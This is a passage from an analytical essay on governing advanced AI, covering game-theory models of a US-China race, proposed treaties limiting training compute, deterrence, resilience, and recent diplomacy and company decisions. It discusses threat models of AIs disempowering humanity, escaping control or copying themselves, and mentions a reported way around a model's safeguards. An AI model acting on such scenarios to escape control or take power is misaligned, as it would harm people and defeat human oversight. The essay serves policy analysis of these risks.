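Domination and incapacitation happen to individuals. If an AI controls what every person on Earth does, it dominates each of them, whether or not they also form an agent. Disenfranchisement concerns the species, but Bales defines it without assuming that the species makes decisions. Humans could have held the lost influence through a democratic consultation of everybody, one dictator's whims, or any other process in which people played a central part, so his definition requires little more than causal control.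 It also covers influence that humans would have had later, which answers the sceptic who says that humans can't lose a power they have never used.

Under this definition, though, one person's control can count as humanity's. If a dictator ruled the world and then lost it to an AI, Bales would count this as human disenfranchisement, even though nearly everyone else had lost their say long before. He acknowledges that losing a cruel dictator's control differs from losing democratic control, but he mostly leaves aside which losses would be bad. He also counts humanity as largely disenfranchised if people keep a flourishing society on Earth while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Many people might not mind this, and there is no procedure for finding out whether humanity does.

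Bales is fairly sceptical that AIs will take over. He finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment depend on speculative assumptions, for example that some AIs will have goals so vast that more resources would always help achieve them. But if such AIs appear, humanity won't have to be an agent for them to disempower it.

### If humanity is only a collection

Ngo's central warning is that AIs could come to determine what happens on Earth. This requires only causal control, so the warning holds up well. The hope that people might steer their future also holds up, though in a more limited form. States can make agreements on particular problems, as Ana and Ben did, but nobody ensures that the agreements fit together or cover everything important.

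Claims about what humanity decides are harder to defend. Someone who says that humanity is choosing to build superintelligence, or should make a deal with it, needs to name the people who would choose or sign. Otherwise they spread responsibility over eight billion people, most of whom nobody has consulted. Collins's view is more helpful here than Wringe's because it directs attention to those who could organise the rest.

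Human values raise the same problem. Goldstein describes AI alignment as designing systems whose goals broadly agree with humanity's. Nearly everyone wants to go on living and to keep their children safe, so an AI whose goals threatened human survival would conflict with humanity's goals however people's goals were combined. The discursive dilemma can't arise where everybody agrees about everything relevant. But people disagree about religion, how far to change human nature, and whether to settle other planets. On such questions humanity has no goals for an AI to agree with. Designers who claim to have matched an AI's goals to humanity's will have chosen some people's goals over others', or combined them by a procedure that most people have never accepted.

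## Whether governing advanced AI needs more coordination than humanity has ever had

States have limited missiles and eradicated a disease without a common ruler, but their agreements could usually survive some failures. India and North Korea, for example, built nuclear bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no disaster followed. Some people think even one such failure with advanced AI would be disastrous, so governing it would be harder than anything states have managed together. Others think that two governments could govern it, that one should get ahead in AI and govern it alone, or that the world needs much less coordination than any of this implies.

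### If one developer is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Engineers train a modern AI system with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals by hand. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system would do in a situation unlike its training. Developers who think they have solved this problem may be wrong, and everyone else would share the consequences.

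If that is right, the least cautious developer decides for all the others. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 52 per cent. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that covers every country, though it isn't a forecast, because most of those projects were nowhere near the frontier.

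Their book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, and their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) give a fuller version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

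The agreement works mainly by controlling hardware, because the largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. Developers could train a model freely with up to 10²² total arithmetic operations, would need approval and monitoring above that, and could not exceed 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that upper limit, so the treaty would prohibit training on a scale that companies have already reached. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster that small could not break the limit quickly.

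Limits on chips alone would soon stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. They therefore want to prohibit some AI research as well. They don't like this part of their proposal, but think inspectors could enforce it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

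The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. Other countries would be encouraged to join, and those that stayed out would face export controls and perhaps sanctions. As a last resort, members could attack facilities that were building superintelligence. The plan therefore requires the United States and China to agree and all other countries to at least comply.

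MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likens governing advanced AI to nuclear non-proliferation and describes it as a kind of problem the international community knows how to solve. Scher and colleagues concede that it would take "unprecedented international cooperation". Both descriptions are partly right. The draft agreement borrows its inspections from treaties on missiles and chemical weapons, so most of its tools are familiar. But on MIRI's assumptions the agreement, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might fail if a single country acted outside it.

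### When a state would hold back

Governments would sign such a treaty only if they preferred it to racing. To see when they might, suppose that two equally capable states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth −1, and both get 0 if neither races. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each gets −*C*. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

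State A's expected payoffs are as follows, with figures for a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good:

| | Neither races | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formula** | 0 | (1 − *p*) − *pC* | −(1 − *p*) − *pC* | −*pC* |
| ***C* = 9, *p* = 5%** | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| ***C* = 9, *p* = 20%** | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

If B races, A always does better by racing too, since holding back would not reduce the risk and would let B win. If B holds back, A gains by racing only if (1 − *p*) − *pC* > 0, or *p* < 1/(1 + *C*). The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below that threshold and in a stag hunt when it is above. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable because neither state wants to race alone, but so is mutual racing.

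When *C* is 9, the threshold is a risk of 10 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, each state would break a promise of restraint if it could get away with it. At 20 per cent, a state that trusts its rival will keep the promise.

The model also gives the amount of trust required. Holding back always costs a state 1 − *p*, whatever its rival does. It avoids an expected loss of *pC*, but only if the rival holds back too. So a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (1 − *p*)/*pC*:

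| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Trust needed when *C* = 9 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

The more dangerous an AI race is, the less the two sides need to trust each other to avoid it. But this depends on how dangerous their leaders think it is, and they may disagree. If one government puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will race. The second, knowing this, will race too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible mistake.

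*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that states are in the stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the main reason people give for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat a great power would also be extremely dangerous. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might be able to overpower their own democracy. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. On these figures, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent, so even quite poor inspections could be enough.

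The conclusion follows easily from those payoffs, but Katzke and Futerman also give an example that points the other way. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one. If American leaders regard a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, they will go ahead. Officials in the Cold War sometimes talked like this, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red". For leaders who feel that way, *C* is hardly worse than losing, and the line between the two games is far above 10 per cent.

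### A more detailed model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race or to pause and make their system safe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pauses are temporary, so one state eventually wins even if both pause. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and, when the winner takes everything, 0 to the loser. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to everyone. The states may be unequal, and nobody is sure how much capability superintelligence requires.

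If the two states are equal and face little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once *C* is above about 1.6. In the simpler model, the threshold for a 15 per cent risk is about 2.3 on the same scale, so the two models roughly agree.

The two models give different results when a catastrophe would be much worse than that. Once *C* is above about 8.9, a state in Roussel and colleagues' model should pause even if its equal rival races, which is never true in the simpler model. This is because a state that pauses in their model still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, the race ends safely. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, in which case a state that paused alone and won would have protected the world only for a while.

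Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose one is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the formulas imply that the leader will pause whatever its rival does, while the laggard will race because racing recklessly is its best hope. This is a reason to doubt that other countries will follow if the leader pauses first.

The 15 per cent risk is estimated from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of something as bad as human extinction. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, and a state's leaders may hold quite different ones. The model also has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, and note that politicians facing an election may prefer a quick advantage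 to their country's long-term interest.

They nevertheless think a moratorium may be closer than people suppose, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Much of their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and government summits from 2023 and 2024. These show that more people were worried, but a government can attend a summit on AI risk and still want to build the most powerful AI.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

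These models treat the risk as a known number, but nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes dangerous. Experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest that this kind of ignorance is particularly bad for cooperation.

*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) divided 400 people into groups of ten and gave each person 20 chips worth real money. If a group contributed enough chips to reach a threshold of 150, it avoided a disaster that would cost each member €15. Players could first propose targets and pledge contributions, but neither was binding. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster, and not knowing exactly how much the disaster would cost made little difference. But when players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, and nearly every group was almost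 certain to suffer the disaster.

The incentives explain the collapse. If a group has contributed 149 chips and knows it needs 150, contributing the last chip saves its owner €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, another chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but 15 cents to the person who contributes it. The more valuable chips cost €1 each. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turned something like a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Groups still failed when the range was fairly wide, but often succeeded when it was narrow.

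AI developers face a wide range of possible danger thresholds. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set their limits low. A treaty can specify a limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, but players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could also set a target, and many ignored it. An agreed limit would be more useful between states that can detect each other's violations, because each could make its own restraint depend on whether the others comply.

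The players in the experiments also had nothing to gain by being first, whereas states developing AI might have something to gain. On the other hand, a dozen officials can learn more about their rivals over several years than strangers can in a laboratory. If the experiments are any guide, a serious accident with a weaker system might help cooperation more than another argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic, because governments would learn something from it about where the danger starts.

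### Bargains between Washington and Beijing

Several proposals start with the two countries that lead in AI and add others later. The most detailed is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't believe that people can prevent superintelligence for good, but thinks people can slow it down until the world is ready.

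Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would be observers without a real vote.

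The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a country hiding the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues would worry more about the missing chips, because they think the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had chips equivalent to ten million H100s, the missing 1.5 per cent would be equivalent to 150,000, more than 9,000 times what Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow in one place without inspection.

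The two plans also differ on how long a deal should last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because they don't know how long it will take to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project wants to finish within a decade or two, because it expects the deal to break down eventually. A short deal may not leave enough time for the safety research, while a long one requires governments to keep to it through several changes of leader. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked for only about two years before the United States left it.

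Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspectors can discover whether a state is cheating but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. *Introducing Plan A* does offer China a reason, since a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. The same reasoning makes it harder to see why the winning country would agree. The United States agrees in the scenario because *Introducing Plan A* assumes from the start that American leaders will make only good choices.

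The philosopher William MacAskill would settle less in advance. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), a note for the research group Forethought, he suggests that the United States commit now to a one-month pause, to begin when a panel of experts judges that AI is about to speed up technological progress enormously. Other countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and what rights, if any, digital minds should have.

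MacAskill thinks a month is short enough for the United States to keep its lead, and that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal its technology or attack it. But a month is very little time to cover so many subjects. In 1945 delegates took two months to complete the UN Charter, starting from a draft the great powers had already prepared. MacAskill answers that most of the work could happen beforehand, that AI could help, and that the delegates could extend the convention.

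It is also unclear why a country about to gain enormous power would keep the promises it made that month. He suggests that the country could agree to develop AI only through an international project from then on, though it would still have to be willing to join. He says the plan is unfinished and that he doesn't currently intend to pursue it, and he expects the United States to have the final say in any case.

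Any of these bargains would work only if each side could check what the other was doing without learning too many of its secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman concluded in 2020 that arms control is so rare mainly because this is hard to do. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to check than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and inspectors could leave ordinary uses of AI alone. But companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell, so inspectors at a frontier laboratory would see much commercial work and perhaps some military work. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to check some international agreements on AI, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as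 weapons.

### Threats in place of promises

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other's AI development without first agreeing to stop it. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI. Those rivals could corrupt its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

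In the two-state model with a 5 per cent risk, a state gains 0.5 by racing alone. Suppose sabotage would stop the project before it became dangerous and leave the racing state 0.5 worse off through ruined equipment and lost time. A state would then lose on average by racing if the chance of successful sabotage were above 50 per cent. The rivals wouldn't have to trust each other, but they would have to find the project in time and be willing to attack it.

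Rendall and colleagues doubt that they would. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that appear harmless. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is nearly finished. They might then panic and take great risks. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Sabotage is therefore least likely early on, when it would be safest, and most likely when one side thinks it is about to lose everything.

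States could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which projects would provoke an attack and by letting others see that they had no such projects. But then they would need some of the inspections and communication that deterrence was supposed to replace.

### The case for getting ahead

If rivals can't trust each other to keep a bargain, one might try to win before the other does. Offensive realism gives a general reason to expect this. Mearsheimer thought the oceans ruled out global domination, but in a 2019 chapter applying the theory to AI, Maurizio Tinnirello argues that AI could make it possible. A state that believes this has a strong reason to seek such power, if only to stop others from getting it.

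Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies should stay well ahead of China, partly because he fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also thinks a lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend several months on safety and still be ahead, while a country level with its rival would have no time to spare. Once the United States had won, in his view, it could set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

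The political scientist Graham Allison calls AI the centre of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", and says the United States can win it. The phrase refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. But he doesn't think rivalry rules out cooperation. In 2023 Allison and Henry Kissinger called for the United States and China to discuss limits on AI, as the Cold War superpowers had done with nuclear weapons.

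Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is reasonable within limits. If a close race carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, but a state with a comfortable lead could reduce this to 5 per cent, then with *C* at 9 the value of racing alone rises from −1 to 0.5. This calculation depends on the rival staying far behind and not responding.

Rendall and colleagues think that is unlikely. Besides the dangers of defeat, war and loss of control, they warn in their October 2026 paper that a race would push armed forces to automate their decisions, perhaps including the launch of nuclear weapons. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI abilities the way they count missiles, and two governments might go to war each expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would add to an existing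 danger there.

They also point out that a lot has to go right for Aschenbrenner's plan to work. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without doing more damage than the United States could bear. American leaders would have to use their lead for safety, though the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have the right goals. And an American monopoly might just as easily put a dictator in power in Washington as keep one from power elsewhere.

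Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some evidence points the other way, since Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. One company's ambition isn't a national policy, but foreign governments may find it hard to distinguish the two.

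A mistaken belief that a rival will race could do as much harm as a correct one. In the two-state model with a 20 per cent risk, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is at least 44 per cent likely to do so. If American officials put that chance at 30 per cent, they will race, and China will then have a good reason to race too, even if it had not planned to.

Some useful steps don't need a treaty. No government wants a rival's AI to escape control, so a country that discovers how to make AI safer has a reason to share the method. The United States did something like this in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such safety research helps both sides even if they keep competing, though a country that felt safer might develop AI faster.

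### Preparing for harm instead of preventing AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AI will make the sudden leap that all these plans are meant to control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They think institutions usually have time to notice such failures and adapt.

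With Rishi Bommasani, they updated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI. A country that prepares its hospitals, power stations and software benefits even if no other country does the same, so resilience mostly avoids the collective action problem that makes treaties difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses such measures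 and why governments have been slow to pay for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic measures could backfire. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their work by oliviahelens, summarises them as saying that rules designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A body that inspects every large data centre and bans some research could protect the companies already in the lead, and a government could use the body against its critics.

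Scher and colleagues agree that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also doubt that defence can always keep up with attack. Designing a new disease may be much cheaper than protecting everyone from it, and attackers could use new AI systems to find weaknesses and exploit them before defenders had fixed them.

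The two sides disagree less about ordinary disasters than this suggests. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, mass unemployment and even war. Their case for a worldwide halt depends on AI that could permanently take power from humans, a loss that preparation might not be able to reverse. Someone who thinks such AI is decades away, or that people would see it coming, can reasonably begin with resilience. But if it could arrive within a few years, resilience measures such as better hospitals and safer software would not be enough, though they would still be worth having.

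### Setting AI beside earlier agreements

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to govern than the weapons states have controlled before, because military and civilian uses are difficult to separate, inspectors can't easily verify compliance, and newcomers can enter the field cheaply. The paper compares AI with past arms control in eight respects and finds AI harder to govern in all of them. On an index it constructs, transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder to govern than nuclear weapons or the climate.

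An index like this depends heavily on the scores its author gives each difficulty. The framework behind it also assumes that a state always does better by not cooperating. Katzke and Futerman deny this for superintelligence, and Roussel and colleagues deny it when the danger is great enough.

A comparison without scores makes it easier to see where the difficulties lie. The entries for AI suppose that superintelligence is possible within years and could be catastrophic:

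| | Parties needed | Can others check? | Time available | If one party defects | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on superintelligence** | The US and China, then anyone with enough chips | Large data centres, yes; research and small clusters, poorly | Perhaps a few years | Possibly disaster for everyone | Possibly world dominance |
| **New START** | Two | Yes, while inspections lasted | Decades | The other can rebuild | Small, since both kept many weapons |
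| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Every state able to build a bomb | Declared sites fairly well, secret ones less so | Years for most bomb programmes | Dangerous, but the world has survived several | Large for a threatened state |
| **Montreal Protocol** | All major producers | Yes, by sampling the air | Decades | Slower recovery | Modest profits |
| **Smallpox eradication** | Every country with the disease | Yes, by searching for cases | No fixed deadline | Possible reinfection | None |

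Several of the difficulties of governing AI have appeared before, though usually not together. Smallpox could have spread again from a single country, but no country gained by keeping it. States could gain a great deal by secretly building nuclear weapons, but some did so without dooming everyone else. The Biological Weapons Convention remained in force despite years of secret Soviet cheating. Governments might have only a few years to create an agreement on superintelligence, and it might have to prevent any such cheating despite temptations as strong as those to build nuclear weapons.

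If one developer can cause a global catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that governing advanced AI has no real precedent. If only a few rich states can build superintelligence and they can monitor one another's data centres, an agreement would look more like a difficult version of the nuclear arms treaty New START. For harms that countries can recover from, each government could do much of the work domestically.

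How many actors an agreement must restrain may depend on when governments act. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. As long as frontier AI needs huge numbers of these chips, two governments and a handful of companies could restrain nearly everyone capable of building it. If better methods eventually let a university train superintelligence on its own computers, an agreement would have to restrain thousands of organisations, any one of which could ruin it in secret.

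## Who takes the decisions about frontier AI now

A few companies and two governments take most of the important decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. They mostly decide separately, and it is often unclear which of them has final authority.

### Who "we" are

Writers on AI governance tend to say that "we" must act soon. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), objects to this habit. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, found the word "we" more than 400 times in Maas's 600 pages, and no mention of an architect. His complaint resembles that of the reader who asked Ngo where his "us" was coming from. Showing that humanity needs global rules doesn't explain why anyone with the power to make them would. States can close markets, withhold chips and coerce companies. Companies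 decide what to build, how fast to build it, what safeguards to use and when to release it. States and companies want different things, and nobody has a plan for using their powers together.

Maas doesn't think the world needs a single design for governing AI. Most uses of AI speed up or change activities that some country's law already covers, so governments can often amend a rule instead of founding an institution. Governments have also created many overlapping schemes, which lets them try different rules and learn from one another. A small group of like-minded countries can agree on a norm that others adopt later. Maas is sceptical about banning AI techniques, because the same technique can have both harmless and harmful uses. He is more hopeful about banning particular uses, such as giving AI a role in the command of nuclear weapons.

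Some international law has grown roughly this way. Chesterman notes that human rights law began with weak promises that many countries were willing to make. Where countries can survive one another's mistakes, a patchwork may be better than a single body, since each country can see how the others' rules work out. A patchwork suits frontier AI less well, because norms take years to spread from small groups, and the countries outside those groups may include the one that matters most. Chesterman thinks the main gap is the lack of any agreed limit on AI that nobody could control or contain. He doubts that governments will agree on one soon, because they have mostly built large institutions after disasters, as they did with the United Nations after the Second World War.

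Others think states are still firmly in charge. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed UN debates and other international meetings on AI until mid-2025. He found that companies and campaigners take part, but that states have the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out what they agree. He and Chesterman can both be right, because diplomats decide what the declarations contain, but nearly all the commitments in them are non-binding and they rarely affect which models a company trains.

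### The United Nations and the summits

In 2024 the UN's advisers on AI counted which countries had joined the seven most important international initiatives on AI governance. The members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all of them. About a hundred countries had joined none, according to Chesterman, the advisers' principal researcher.

That September the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact. They promised that by 2030 their own laws on digital technology would comply with international law, including human rights law, but they could only "call on" companies to respect human rights. The compact also provided for a scientific panel, which first met in July 2026, and a global dialogue where governments discuss AI policy, but neither can forbid anything. Chesterman recalls that governments did not want a more ambitious body and had no money for one.

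The scientific panel might still make agreement easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated much better when they knew roughly where the danger began, and a panel that governments trusted could reduce the uncertainty about where it begins for AI. The panel would need evidence about the newest models, but the companies that train them hold most of that evidence.

A series of summits has run alongside the UN's work. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments jointly warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Several countries then set up institutes to test models for safety. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that the companies would set themselves.

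The international AI summits gave nobody the power to block a model, and by the Paris summit in February 2025 the organisers had replaced "safety" with "action" in the title. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the summit was more like a trade show. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and both renamed their safety institutes that year. India, which hosted the next summit in February 2026, emphasised AI's impact and how countries could share its benefits. This was a reasonable choice for a country without a leading AI company, since such countries have little power to slow frontier AI but may be able to bargain for access to it.

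### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the talks "candid and constructive". That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The US and Chinese governments have talked more since President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry announced before the White House did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though they meant AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China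 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a limit on the talks from the start, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

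When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would also be very hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed up a strike or simply approved what a computer recommended.

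The incident channel may be more useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It didn't limit weapons, but it let their leaders clear up misunderstandings before anyone acted on them. A similar channel for AI could give the two governments some joint control over how they respond to an accident, though not over what their companies build.

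The United States has affected what China can build much more through export controls, which don't need China's agreement. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department also moved to restrict the advanced chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. But Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry catches up, the United States will lose much of this power.

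American policy can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put controls on some advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Chesterman recounts that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on chips.

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called for the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*,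 2026), but denied that he was downplaying the risk (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Congress could have acted without him, but Garekar found it divided and inactive (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

Some prominent scientists in China support limits on AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, met Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They signed a statement of red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is some evidence that influential people in China take the danger seriously, though scientists don't make Chinese policy.

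### What companies decide, and when a government overrules them

An American company doesn't need a licence to start training a model. The Trump administration has arranged to examine frontier models before release, mainly because of cybersecurity worries. But Chesterman notes that companies take part voluntarily and that the benchmarking process is classified.

Companies have also made promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. Rousseau's hunter reasons the same way when he leaves his post because he expects his neighbour to leave too. This reasoning may well be correct for a company acting alone, and it is consistent with the call for an industry-wide slowdown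 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was making seven months later. But the change also shows that such a promise gives others little assurance, since the company can withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

Companies can also resist governments. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense quarrelled in public because Amodei didn't want the company's Claude models to make lethal decisions or be used for mass surveillance of Americans. A government has many ways to respond to a company that resists, and in June the US government used one of them, though over a different issue.

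On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government gave no written details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

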